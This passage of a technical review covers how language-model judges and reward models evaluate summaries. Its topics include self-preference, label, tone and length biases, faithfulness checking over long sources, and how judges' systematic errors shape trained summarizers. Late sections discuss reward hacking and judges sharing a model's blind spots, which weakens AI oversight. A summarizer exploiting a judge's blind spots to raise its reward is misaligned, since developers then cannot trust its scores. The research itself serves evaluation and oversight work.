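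| Judge | Informativeness | Faithfulness | Coherence | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.40 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.37 |

A single judge's figures may partly reflect that judge's general leniency. The averages across the five judges are more reliable, because the judges cannot all be more lenient than one another.

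Liu and colleagues conclude that self-preference is most visible in coherence and conciseness, because including a judge's own vote changed which side came out ahead only for those two qualities. But judges favored their own summaries most on faithfulness. Human summaries kept their lead there only because it was already wide and four other judges diluted the biased vote. An AI labeler usually works alone, with no other votes to dilute its bias, and faithfulness is one of the main qualities it has to judge.

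Not all model judges favor their own summaries. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, introduced MSumBench, a set of summaries of 150 documents in English and Chinese. They compared each judge's scores for its own summaries with the average from other judges. Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated its own summaries, but Llama 3.1 70B underrated its own. A judge that is strict with every summary could appear to underrate itself, so such comparisons need to account for strictness.

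### Why the studies disagree

The quality of the human summaries probably explains most of the disagreement over whether model judges prefer human or model writing. On CNN/DailyMail, people preferred a model's summaries to the human ones. In Liu and colleagues' study, where the human summaries included editors' synopses of novels and official summaries of laws, people preferred the human ones. In both cases, the judges leaned the same way as people. Liu and colleagues also paid 81 people to write 120 new summaries, allowing up to two hours for each, and the human summaries' lead over the models' in informativeness and faithfulness grew on all five datasets.

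The size of the judge also matters, but its effects are mixed. A more capable judge should notice more of what a fluent summary leaves out, which would help explain why the 2026 models favored the human summaries. But GPT-4 was better than the smaller models at recognizing its own work, and the much stronger models of 2026 still overrated their own work. Among Fang and colleagues' small judges, Gemma models with 4 and 12 billion parameters behaved alike.

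The rating format can also change the result. Llama 2 favored its own summaries when it compared pairs, but hardly at all when it scored summaries one at a time. MSumBench's judges checked individual sentences and key facts, which gives a general impression of style less chance to affect the result. Separate scores can't fully explain why Liu and colleagues' judges favored human summaries, though, because those judges also put the human summaries first in the overall rankings. No study has varied the judge, the human summaries and the format independently.

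### Verdicts that follow a label

A model judge can give an explanation that sounds convincing but cites features that did not determine its choice. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) call this rationalization bias in *Faithful or Fabricated?* Lee and colleagues' labeler may have done something like this when it credited the Giardia diagnosis to whichever summary it preferred.

To hold quality fixed, the researchers had one model write two paraphrases with the same content. Two people independently compared 100 such pairs; one called 94 of them ties and the other 92. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters then judged 1,000 pairs. With a plain prompt and no labels, they split their choices fairly evenly and never declared a tie, although the prompt allowed it. The researchers then labeled one paraphrase as written by a language model and the other as produced by older software that extracts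 sentences. Three judges chose the paraphrase labeled as a language model's in all 1,000 pairs, and the other two chose it in 860 and 750.

Labels still biased the judges when they were told to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. The judges declared ties in 71% to 84% of pairs without labels but only 8% to 22% with them. A method called Proof-Before-Preference worked much better. The judge first writes notes on each criterion, quoting the passages that support them, and then scores the summaries using only those notes. With this method, judges declared ties in 82% to 94% of pairs whether or not they saw labels.

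When the researchers swapped the labels, most judges still chose the same paraphrase, which is hard to explain if the label had decided the verdict. The paper describes this in one place as following the misleading label and in another as moving away from it. When the two summaries were identical but had different labels, the judges declared a tie about 98% of the time. The study therefore shows that irrelevant information can change a verdict between similar summaries, but not exactly how.

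The evidence about the explanations is even weaker. When a judge gave the same verdict with and without a label, its explanation usually changed a great deal. About 43% of these explanations matched the label for Mistral 7B, but 10% or less did for three of the five judges.

Proof-Before-Preference also needs a harder test. Ties were nearly always the right answer in this one, so a judge that declared every pair a tie would have done very well. Before relying on the method, a developer should check that it still finds real differences between summaries.

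A developer can leave authors' names out of the prompt, but the tone of a summary is harder to remove. When Tapwal and colleagues made one summary more assertive without changing its facts, 4% to 11% of verdicts shifted toward it under the plain prompt. Listing the criteria raised this to between 8% and 14%, and Proof-Before-Preference lowered it to 2% or less. Hosking and colleagues found a similar weakness in human raters, whom confident writing led to miss factual errors.

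### Length bias in judges and reward models

Tapwal and colleagues tested for length bias in the same way, by padding one summary with fluent repetition. The padding moved 4% to 11% of verdicts toward the padded summary under the plain prompt and 9% to 14% when the prompt listed criteria, possibly because a judge told to look for completeness counts repetition as added content. With Proof-Before-Preference, the shift was again no more than 2%.

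Training on human labels doesn't prevent length bias. The larger reward model trained by Stiennon and colleagues was about as good as people at recognizing edits that improved a summary by making it longer, but 10 to 14 points worse when the improved summary was shorter. It preferred the shorter, improved version 62.6% of the time, against 76.4% for people. An appendix to the paper gives 66.0% and 76.2% for these edits, and 89.2% and 88.6% for improvements that made the summary longer.

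The reward model's preference for longer summaries may come partly from the raters' labels. In pairs written by the larger supervised baseline, raters chose the longer summary 56.9% of the time and the reward model 60.3%. In pairs written by the trained policy, the figures were 55.8% and 59.8%. The reward model seems to have learned a mild preference from the raters and amplified it.

Some of the raters' preference for longer summaries was reasonable. When the trained policy summarized news articles, its summaries averaged 175 characters, and each additional 100 characters was associated with a rise of 0.87 points on the seven-point scale. For the human-written summaries, which averaged 314 characters, the rise was only 0.14 points. Extra length helps more when a summary is too short to cover the main points, but a reward model trained mostly on short summaries may keep rewarding length after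 it stops helping.

Two simpler tests show that the reward models sometimes favor words that add nothing. In the first, researchers compared a post's title with the same title written twice. The smaller model scored the single title higher 84.6% of the time and the larger model only 58.4% of the time, so a bigger model isn't always safer. In the second, they added "What should I do?" to summaries of embarrassing stories whose posters weren't asking for advice. The smaller model scored the original summary higher only 34.3% of the time, compared with 74.5% for the larger model.

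Length bias doesn't always determine which summary a judge prefers. In Liu and colleagues' study, the human summaries were shorter relative to their sources than the models' summaries on all five datasets, but the judges still ranked the human summaries higher.

### Checks a practitioner can run

Self-preference matters most when the two summaries in a pair have different authors, as in FeedSum, or when a judge compares finished summarizers. If the same policy wrote both summaries, the judge can't favor one because of who wrote it, though it may still favor the one closer to its own style. Length and tone can bias the judge's choice in any pair.

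| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare a judge's scores for its own summaries with other judges' scores, allowing for strictness | Self-preference | A preference that all the judges share |
| Have people rate a sample, then look at pairs they consider equal | Any consistent lean in the judge's choices | Errors that people overlook too |
| Paraphrase the judge's own summaries | Reliance on familiar wording | Whether the paraphrase also made the summary worse |
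| Add a label or a more assertive tone to one of two equivalent summaries | Influence of that cue | Whether the judge can recognize real differences in quality |
| Pad summaries, or use edits that improve them by shortening them | Length bias | Any bias unrelated to length |

None of these requires a large dataset. With 200 shortening edits, a gap like the one between 62.6% and 76.4% would be about three standard errors, enough to distinguish it from chance. The developer should report shortening and lengthening edits separately, because averaging them can hide the bias.

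The high faithfulness scores that judges gave their own summaries call for a more specific test. A developer can insert the same false detail into one of the judge's summaries and into another model's summary of the same source, then compare how far each score falls. If the score for the judge's own summary falls less across many such pairs, the judge is more lenient toward errors in its own writing. Like other tests with planted errors, this one covers only the kinds of error the developer thinks to insert.

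## Judging summaries of sources too long for a rater to read

Most of the evidence so far comes from Reddit posts and news articles, which a rater can read in a few minutes. Model judges should be most useful for sources that no rater has time to read. Since 2025, some models have accepted prompts of a million tokens, the length of about eight novels.

A model that can take a long source as input may still fail to use much of it. Long sources also make the model's judgments harder to check, because checking them requires labels from people who know the source.

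### What to ask the judge and how to show it the source

A developer has to choose a question for the judge and a way of supplying the source. The two choices are largely independent.

| Question for the judge | How it works | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Which summary is better? | The judge compares two whole summaries | A general impression can hide individual errors |
| Is each claim true? | A model splits the summary into single claims, and the judge checks them one by one | The judge never looks for what the summary left out |
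| Does the summary cover a checklist? | The judge looks for listed facts | Important facts may be missing from the list |

| Way of supplying the source | How it works | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Whole source | Everything goes into one prompt | Each judgment is expensive, and the judge may overlook details |
| Retrieved passages | A search program picks the passages most similar to a claim | The evidence may be spread across the source |
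| Chunk by chunk | The judge reads the source in order and updates its notes | A mistake in the notes carries over to later chunks |
| Agent | A model searches and reads the documents with software tools | It may stop before it has found everything |

### Raters who had already read the book

In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) avoided paying people to read by hiring annotators who had already read the books for pleasure. They recruited 14 native English speakers and chose 26 of the books they had read, with an average length of 121,000 tokens. Nearly all were novels from 2023 or 2024, which were unlikely to be in the models' training data.

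Five models summarized each book by hierarchical merging, in which a model summarizes each chunk and then merges neighboring summaries until only one is left. GPT-4 split the 130 summaries into claims that made sense on their own. The annotators labeled 3,158 claims as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, and gave reasons and quotations. They could search the text of the book. Annotators spent about 11 hours on each book and were paid $200 for it. The total was $5,200, or $40 per summary, which did not include any pay for the original reading.

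Claude 3 Opus wrote the most faithful summaries, with 91% of its claims rated faithful. The other four models scored between 69% and 78%. Every claim was rated faithful in only four of the 130 summaries.

The researchers classified 205 of the unfaithful claims. Of these, 50.2% needed indirect reasoning to refute, while the book directly contradicted 36.8%. Even a claim about a simple event can be hard to check. One summary of the novel *Yellowface* says that a dead writer's mother confronts June, who has sold the dead writer's manuscript. The annotator rejected this because the confrontation never happens, but no single passage proves that, so a judge has to know the whole book.

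### Why 92% accuracy can mean little

Kim and colleagues then tested model judges on seven of the shorter books. They used 723 claims, of which annotators had rated 654 faithful and 69 unfaithful, and left out claims that were partly supported or unverifiable.

A judge that approved every claim without opening a book would be right 90.5% of the time and catch no errors. The researchers therefore reported the F1 score for unfaithful claims:

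$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

$P$ is precision, the share of flagged claims that are unfaithful, and $R$ is recall, the share of unfaithful claims that the judge flags. The best judge, Claude 3 Opus with the whole book in its prompt, had an F1 of 0.582.

Suppose 69 claims are false, and a judge flags 72 claims as false, 41 of them correctly. Its precision is 41/72 = 0.57, its recall is 41/69 = 0.59, and its F1 is 0.58. Its accuracy is 92%, even though it missed 28 false claims and wrongly flagged 31 true ones.

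These counts reproduce both of the published F1 scores for Claude 3 Opus, one for unfaithful claims and one for faithful claims. The same calculation gives approximate counts for the other setups:

| Judge and evidence | F1 on unfaithful claims | False claims caught, of 69 | True claims wrongly flagged, of 654 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, no evidence | 0.167 | 55 | 534 | 24% |
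| GPT-4 Turbo, annotators' quotations | 0.259 | 57 | 315 | 55% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, five retrieved passages | 0.249 | 41 | 219 | 66% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, whole book | 0.386 | 28 | 48 | 88% |
| Claude 3 Opus, whole book | 0.582 | 41 | 31 | 92% |

With retrieved passages, GPT-4 Turbo caught as many false claims as Claude 3 Opus did with the whole book, but it also rejected a third of the true ones, apparently because it treated claims without evidence in the passages as false. The five passages contained at most 1,280 tokens, roughly 1% of a typical book. The annotators' quotations were also short and often referred to characters by pronouns, so someone who hadn't read the book couldn't always tell who they were about.

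Human readers also disagree with each other. A second annotator labeled 115 claims from two books and agreed with the original annotator on 91.3% of them, with a kappa of 0.62 (kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement). If the two flagged about the same number of claims, scoring one against the other would give an F1 of about 0.67. The sample is small, but it suggests that Claude 3 Opus's F1 of 0.58 is not far below what a second human reader would score.

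A preference label can be more reliable than the judgments of individual claims behind it, because some mistakes cancel out. For example, if two summaries make 25 claims each, and one contains two false claims and the other four, a model with Claude 3 Opus's error rates would identify the more faithful summary about 70% of the time by counting the claims it flags as false. This assumes that its mistakes are independent and that ties are broken at random.

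Checking claims this way is expensive because the judge needs the whole book for each one. At $5 per million input tokens, checking the 24 claims in an average summary would cost about $15 before any discount for repeated text, compared with $40 for a human annotator.

### Newer tests and newer judges

The FABLES judges date from early 2024, and current models are far more capable. Researchers have since built better versions of the test. *CLIPPER* (2025) uses 479 public-domain novels averaging 90,000 tokens. It pairs each true claim with a subtly different false one, and a judge gets credit only for classifying both correctly. A judge that approves everything therefore scores zero, and random guessing scores 25%.

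*VeriTrail* (2025) extends the FABLES data for 22 of the books, with about 33 claims per book, of which 14% are not fully supported. It also keeps the intermediate summaries from hierarchical merging, which make it possible to trace an unsupported claim to the stage where it first appeared. A judge that sees only the book and the final summary can at best detect that the claim is wrong.

Some of the clearest figures for judges from 2025 and 2026 come from shorter sources. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), who work at the company Hosho, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 1,100 claims from 11 fact-checking datasets. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of bad items the judge flags and the share of good items it approves, so a judge that approves everything scores 0.5.

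The three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but its extra capability made almost no difference without the source.

The FABLES counts for Claude 3 Opus give a balanced accuracy of about 0.77. The claims are too different to compare this figure directly with the newer scores, but those scores show that checking claims against even a short source is still difficult.

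### What else the judge sees

The 11 datasets cover several tasks, so Kumar and colleagues also ran a test on news summaries alone. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash check 632 sentences from 310 summaries for errors, with different material in its prompt each time. The reference summary is a human-written summary of the same article.

| Shown with the model's summary | Wrong sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
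|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.544 | 0.565 |
| Reference summary | about 95% | 85% | 0.535 | 0.552 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.739 | 0.769 |
| Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.579 | 0.618 |

As in the FABLES test, access to the source mainly stopped the judge from rejecting true statements. Adding the reference summary undid 82% of the gain in precision. Two good summaries of the same article often include different facts, and the judge seems to have treated anything missing from the reference as unsupported. Repeating the runs with a reference gave almost the same result, but only for one judge and one dataset. A reference did help on questions with a single correct answer.

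Giving the judge an expert's summary of a 500-page report instead of the report itself would save money, but the judge might then penalize every correct detail that the expert left out. This risk is greater for long sources because two good summaries of a long source can overlap less.

Kumar and colleagues also found that a judge may need only a small part of the source. They selected the three sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the source in total. With only these sentences, the judge's recall was 0.908, compared with 0.927 with the full source. However, false alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, enough to miss the target the researchers had set in advance.

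That result comes from question answering. On summaries from the HaluEval benchmark, choosing the evidence in advance lowered balanced accuracy slightly, from 0.692 to 0.680. In another HaluEval test, even giving the judge the full source raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700, and having the judge restate the source first lowered accuracy to 0.665.

The researchers suspect the judge couldn't use sources that long, but HaluEval's summaries are of news articles, which are much shorter than books. The benchmark also treats published summaries as faithful, so a judge loses points for flagging real errors in them.

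### Feedback from a judge that cannot see enough

A judge's mistakes do more damage when a model revises its work in response to them. Kumar and colleagues tested this with instructions containing requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit. Two small models wrote 1,080 responses, which met 84% of the requirements. The models then revised their responses after different kinds of feedback:

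| Feedback before the revision | Requirements met afterward |
|---|---|
| From a judge shown only the response | 70% |
| An instruction to revise, with no other feedback | 87% |
| From a judge shown the response and the instructions | 88% |
| An exact list of the failed requirements | 90% |

When the judge saw only the response, the revisions fixed 90 requirements and broke 331. On a subset of 300 responses, performance fell in each of three rounds, from 85% to 68%. Letting the judge see the user's request with the requirements removed helped little.

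Feedback from a judge without the source material also lowered accuracy on factual questions from 77% to 73%. The drop on arithmetic was small enough to be chance. When the judges could see the necessary material, Claude Haiku's feedback improved results on all three tasks, but Gemini's gave little or no benefit on factual questions and arithmetic.

None of these experiments involved summaries, but a summarizer faces a similar problem when it revises its work using feedback from a judge that has only a few retrieved passages. If the judge rejects true statements because it can't find the evidence, the summarizer may delete them, which makes the summary less complete without making it more faithful.

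### Why claim checking misses omissions

Checking a summary's claims against the source can reveal an omission only by luck. Suppose a long meeting transcript shows that a team approved a $40,000 budget on condition that testing finishes in May, and that the project's leader resigned an hour later. If the summary includes only the approval, a judge who searches the transcript for it would probably find the condition too and, if attentive, could notice that the summary omits it. But nothing in the summary would give the judge a reason to search for the resignation.

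A judge looking for omissions has to start from the source. *OmitEHR* (2026), which covers summaries of hospital records, assesses each source sentence for salience and coverage. Salience is the probability that a clinician would include its content in a summary. Coverage records whether the model's summary states the content directly, reflects it indirectly or leaves it out. A sentence with high salience and no coverage is a likely omission.

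The method learns salience from summaries that clinicians wrote in the past, and it considers the entire record because something later can make an earlier detail important. In a novel, a locked drawer in chapter 2 may seem trivial until someone opens it in chapter 30, and a judge that sees one chunk at a time can't tell that the drawer matters. But because the method learns from past summaries, anything clinicians habitually leave out will get a low salience score.

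Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, test coverage by changing the source. In the example, they might replace "May" with "August" in the transcript and leave the summary unchanged. They then compare how probable a language model finds the summary given each version, using the average log-probability per token:

$$\ell(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log p(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})$$

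Here $x$ is the source, $y$ is the summary, $|y|$ is its length in tokens, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the summary before token $t$. Changing the source should make the summary less probable if it mentions May, and should barely affect the probability if it leaves the date out. A judge doesn't have to notice that something is missing, but someone still has to choose which facts to test. The researchers tested the method on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, and they warn that the score also depends on wording, not only on whether a fact is covered.

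A coverage score needs a separate check for faithfulness, because an invented detail doesn't reduce coverage. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of clinical notes, makes this point and recommends running a faithfulness judge alongside the coverage score. A specially developed prompt handled both omissions and invented content, and ranked pairs with invented content correctly 97.8% of the time, but it needs calibrating for each new setting.

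### Legal cases and checklists

In *GAVEL*, Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026) used a checklist to study summaries of 100 civil rights lawsuits, 83 of which began in 2025. Each case had between about 32,000 and 512,000 tokens of documents. Legal experts, who take one to four hours per summary, had already summarized each case for a public website.

The checklist has 26 items, including the filing date, the parties, the court's rulings and the terms of any settlement. A model judge finds the information for each item in the expert's summary and the model's summary, then compares the two. Precision is the share of the model's details that match the expert's, and recall is the share of the expert's details that the model included. A single-value item gets half credit if one summary's answer contains the other's.

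Twelve models summarized the cases from prompts that included the checklist definitions. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 66.6% precision and 55.3% recall. Ten of the models had precision at least 10 points higher than their recall. Dou and colleagues conclude that the models omitted more than they invented.

The difference is probably larger than these figures suggest, because the comparison is with the expert's summary, not the court documents. A true detail that the expert left out lowers precision as much as an invented one, so a precision of 66.6% doesn't mean that a third of the details were false.

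Some of the omissions resulted from the length of the summaries. For the longest cases, the experts wrote about 1,200 words, while most of the commercial models wrote 500 to 800. But length doesn't explain why the omissions were so uneven. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.97 out of 1 for the filing date and between 0 and 0.12 on the three settlement items. Settlement terms appear in only 8 of the 100 cases and usually come near the end of the documents. The names of the parties recur throughout, so a model can get them right even if it misses parts of the text.

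This fits the lead in informativeness that human summaries had in Liu and colleagues' study, which included very long novels.

When a model processed the documents chunk by chunk and filled in the checklist as it went, its recall was 28 points higher than the average for summaries by the top five models. This shows that a judge could find many of the facts that summaries leave out, though it isn't a fair test of summarizing, because a list of extracted facts has no length limit.

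Dou and colleagues found that 78% of the expert summaries included facts outside the checklist's 26 categories, and those summaries averaged 6.8 such facts each. They had the judge compare these facts separately. Otherwise, a summary could leave them all out and lose no points.

### Finding the facts without an expert summary

Most long sources don't come with an expert summary, so the judge has to fill in the checklist from the documents. To test this, Dou and colleagues spent 160 hours collecting human annotations, including 5,442 for individual checklist items. They compared three methods of extracting information from the court documents:

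| Method | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole source, one checklist item at a time | GPT-4.1 | 46.9 |
| Agent, one run for each item | Qwen3 30B-A3B | 43.5 |
| Chunk by chunk | Qwen3 30B-A3B | 38.8 |

GPT-5 scored 72.2 when it only had to find the items in an expert's summary. Reading the documents is therefore much harder, but part of the difference comes from deciding what matters, because a model gets no credit for a correct detail in the documents if the expert didn't think it worth including.

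Chunk-by-chunk reading had high recall, but the model kept wrong entries on its checklist as it read on and filled in items that the experts had left blank. The agent could list the documents, search them for a phrase, read up to 10,000 tokens at a time and revise its checklist. It had higher precision and lower recall, as one would expect from a method that doesn't read everything, and used 59% fewer tokens than chunk-by-chunk reading with the same model.

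The agent worked better with a separate run for each item than when it looked for all 26 at once. GPT-oss 20B used phrase searches for most of its steps, while Qwen3 mostly opened and read documents. A judge that relies on phrase searches may miss an event that the documents describe in unexpected words.

The ranking of methods may not hold for current models. GPT-4.1 is probably stronger than Qwen3, so its lead doesn't show that reading the whole source is the best method. On ten medical reviews averaging 60,000 tokens, the agent scored 39.5, the highest of the three methods.

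### Turning the judgments into training labels

Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *LongReward*, combined several of these methods to train models on documents of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. For each document and question, which could be a request for a summary, the model being trained wrote ten responses. The judge, GLM-4, gave each response four scores from 0 to 10:

- Helpfulness and logical consistency, which it judged from the question and response without the document.
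- Faithfulness, for which it split the response into factual statements and compared each with five retrieved passages of 128 tokens.
- Completeness, for which it extracted relevant information from every 4,096-token chunk of the document, then checked the response against the combined notes.

The faithfulness score for a response with $n$ statements is:

$$F = \frac{10}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i$$

A statement's value $a_i$ is 1 if the passages fully support it, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they don't support it at all. The reward is the average of the four scores. The responses with the highest and lowest rewards become the preferred and rejected responses in a training pair, and DPO trains the model on these pairs.

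Averaging can favor a less faithful summary. Suppose one summary has 20 statements, one of them unsupported, and scores 9.5 for faithfulness and 5 for completeness. Another has three unsupported statements out of 20 and scores 8.5 for faithfulness and 8 for completeness. If their other scores are equal, the second summary's average is half a point higher. This resembles the averaging bias that Zhang and colleagues suspected in human labels, but here the developer can correct it by changing the weights.

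To test the labels, the LongReward team rated 464 pairs of responses by hand. Their method's labels matched the human ratings on 66.2% of pairs, compared with 57.1% when the same judge saw the whole document and chose the better response. Leaving out either faithfulness or completeness lowered agreement to 57.8%, so nearly all of the advantage depended on having both.

Training on the labels helped, but less clearly for summarizing than for answering questions. GPT-4o scored the results by comparing them with reference answers. The team also trained models on labels from an ordinary reward model that was not given the source.

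| Task and model | Before preference training | Labels made without the source | LongReward labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Llama 3.1 8B | 39.6 | 42.7 | 43.2 |
| Summaries, GLM-4 9B | 42.1 | 48.2 | 48.5 |
| Questions about several documents, Llama 3.1 8B | 44.5 | 49.6 | 55.8 |
| Questions about several documents, GLM-4 9B | 50.9 | 57.4 | 58.8 |

For summaries, labels made without looking at the source worked almost as well as labels made with it. Most of the improvement may have come from better writing or fuller answers, which a judge can recognize without the source. GPT-4o's comparison with a reference may also have been too crude to detect better faithfulness or coverage.

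In a blind comparison on 50 varied requests, two of the researchers preferred the responses of the Llama model trained with LongReward 54% of the time and those of the untrained version 8% of the time. The rest were ties. The trained model's responses also contained more facts, 32.9 on average compared with 21.8, and an automatic check found that the share of supported facts had risen from 91.9% to 92.9%. Those figures imply that the average number of unsupported facts per response rose from about 1.8 to 2.3, even though the supported share was slightly higher.

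The method requires dozens of calls to the judge for each response. A developer could avoid some of these calls by extracting the notes for the completeness score once and using them for all ten responses, since the notes depend only on the document and the question.

### Reward models and long inputs

A trained reward model would be cheaper to run, but one trained on short texts may fail on long ones. In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) used questions about long documents and artificial reasoning problems to test four models that write out their verdicts. Most were accurate when the input was under 1,000 tokens. By 4,000 tokens, only a few pages, all four scored below the 50% expected from random guessing.

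The models often gave answers in the wrong format, which counted as errors, or wrote an explanation that contradicted their verdict, so some of these failures had little to do with judgment. One model with 70 billion parameters scored 0% on the reasoning problems at 128,000 tokens, where random guessing would probably have scored higher.

Tang and colleagues improved several smaller models by training them on examples whose correct verdict was easier to establish. A strong model first judged responses using only the relevant parts of a document. The researchers then put the rest of the document back and trained the smaller models to reach the same verdict from the full text. Further training rewarded explanations that matched the verdict.

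On 200 pairs of summaries, the two best trained models, each with about 8 billion parameters, chose the summary labeled better 68.5% and 68.0% of the time, compared with 57.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the benchmark gives that label to the summary with the higher ROUGE-L score, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a reference summary. A complete and accurate summary in different words can score lower than a worse one that uses the reference's phrasing.

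ROUGE-L is an especially weak standard for long documents. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) compared 14 evaluation methods with human judgments of more than 1,500 summaries, including summaries of documents of up to 27,000 words. ROUGE and similar measures correlated weakly or even negatively with the human judgments. Gemini's judgments may therefore have been right where they differed from ROUGE-L.

How Tang and colleagues created the summaries suggests a better test. To produce summaries of different quality, they cut off 20% or 50% of some sources before a model summarized them. A summary written from half a report can't include anything found only in the other half. Researchers could check which important facts it left out and use those omissions as the right answer, without comparing wording.

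### Long summaries are another problem

Newer benchmarks for judges often use long outputs instead of long sources. For *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected expert judgments of research reports, scientific surveys and other texts averaging 9,250 tokens. Such benchmarks test whether a judge can assess a long text's organization and depth, but usually not whether it can check the text against an even longer source.

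The judges' accuracy varied widely between tasks. Giving GPT-5.2 a list of criteria raised its accuracy from 47% to 71% on one set of research reports, but lowered it from 33% to 20% when the model ranked the content of scientific surveys. A prompt that works for one kind of report therefore needs testing again on another.

Huang, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Long-form RewardBench* that the best of more than 20 reward models scored 74.9% on long responses. Except in mathematical reasoning, the answers treated as correct came from GPT-4o's scores and a second check by Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a reward model could lose points for marking down an error that both of those models had missed.

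The researchers also inserted known errors at different points in responses of different lengths, which avoids that problem. For models that write out their verdicts, accuracy depended on both the response's length and the error's position. Reward models that only output a score were less affected by length.

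## Errors the judge shares with the summarizer, and what training does to them

Model judges miss errors, reject true statements and change their verdicts when the order of the summaries changes, yet some of the summarizers trained on their labels turned out well. The outcome depends largely on whether the judge's mistakes cancel out, because random mistakes slow training, but a summarizer learns the mistakes its judge makes consistently.

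### Random and systematic errors

Suppose a labeler always recognizes the better summary but records the wrong choice at random 20% of the time. With enough of these labels, a reward model learns that the better summary wins 80% of the time, which corresponds to scoring it about 1.39 points higher. Clean labels would widen this gap, but the reward model still ranks the summaries correctly, so the policy still learns to write the better kind.

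The same holds for close calls. If clean labels would favor summary A with probability $p$, and the labeler flips a share $e$ of them, the recorded labels favor A with probability:

$$p' = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If the labeler flips 20% of labels ($e = 0.2$), a 70% preference for A becomes 62%. A stays ahead as long as the labeler flips fewer than half the labels. The margin shrinks to 60% of its original size, so the developer needs roughly $1/0.6^2 \approx 2.8$ times as many labels to measure it equally well.

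Suppose a labeler never flips labels at random but doesn't notice when a summary leaves out the condition attached to a decision. When two summaries differ only in whether they mention the condition, it picks the shorter one. If such pairs make up 5% of the data and it judges all the others correctly, it is more accurate than the random flipper, at 95% versus 80%. But training on its labels teaches the policy to drop conditions, and adding more labels reinforces this. Even a labeler that was indifferent to the condition would do some harm, because a policy with limited space would learn to fill that space with content that raises its reward.

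*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score as a sum:

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality, $B$ is the judge's bias and $\epsilon$ is random noise, the only part that averaging removes. Bias does damage when it depends on what the summary contains. A constant bias is harmless because it cancels when two summaries are compared. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found that a uniform shift in the training ratings barely affected a reward model.

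In the same paper's test of random errors, the reward model scored 80.4% on a standard test of preferences when 25% of the labels were randomly corrupted, 75.7% when 50% were, and 53.2%, close to chance, when all the labels were random. In a simulation with 300,000 comparisons, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) found the same scaling trend as with clean labels even though 33.6% of the labels were wrong. Its theory predicts that the trend takes more comparisons to appear when labels are noisy.

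Random errors also do limited damage when they affect the reward directly. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write short programs and randomly reversed some of the test results used as its reward. With 20% of results reversed, the model's average score stayed within 1 point of the 89.0% it reached with correct results, though given the uncertainty, the loss could be almost 3 points. With 30% reversed, it scored about 2 points lower than with correct results.

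The researchers drew new random errors each time a problem came up, which they note does not model persistent blind spots. When they replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether programs would pass, the best score was 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 90.0% with real tests. These judges differed in both how often and how they erred, so the drop can't be attributed to systematic errors alone.

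Errors in real preference labels are probably not spread evenly. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that they cluster on complex or ambiguous items. If the difficult items in a set of summaries tend to involve the same kind of omission, collecting more labels from the same source will not average the errors out.

### When two readers miss the same errors

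A second reader helps only by catching errors the first one misses. Suppose people miss 30% of the errors in a set of summaries and a model judge misses 20%. If their misses are independent, together they miss $0.3 \times 0.2 = 6\%$. If people also miss every error the judge misses, together they miss 20%, and the people catch nothing that the judge doesn't.

Most real cases fall in between. If $a$ and $b$ are the two miss rates and $\rho$ is the correlation between the misses, the share that both miss is:

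$$ab + \rho\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}$$

Suppose a source contains 1,000 facts that are easy to misread, and the summarizer and the judge each misread 100 of them. If their mistakes are independent, the judge misreads about 10 of the summarizer's 100 and can catch the other 90. If both misread the same facts in the same way, the judge catches none, and it marks the summary down whenever the summarizer gets one of those facts right during training. The judge reads 90% of the facts correctly in both cases, so its overall accuracy doesn't show whether it shares the summarizer's errors.

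It is less of a problem when the judge and the summarizer misread the same fact in different ways, because the judge will still reject the summarizer's version. A useful measure of shared error therefore has to count how often two models give the same wrong answer.

### Evidence that models err alike

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built such a measure for multiple-choice questions. It compares how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would:

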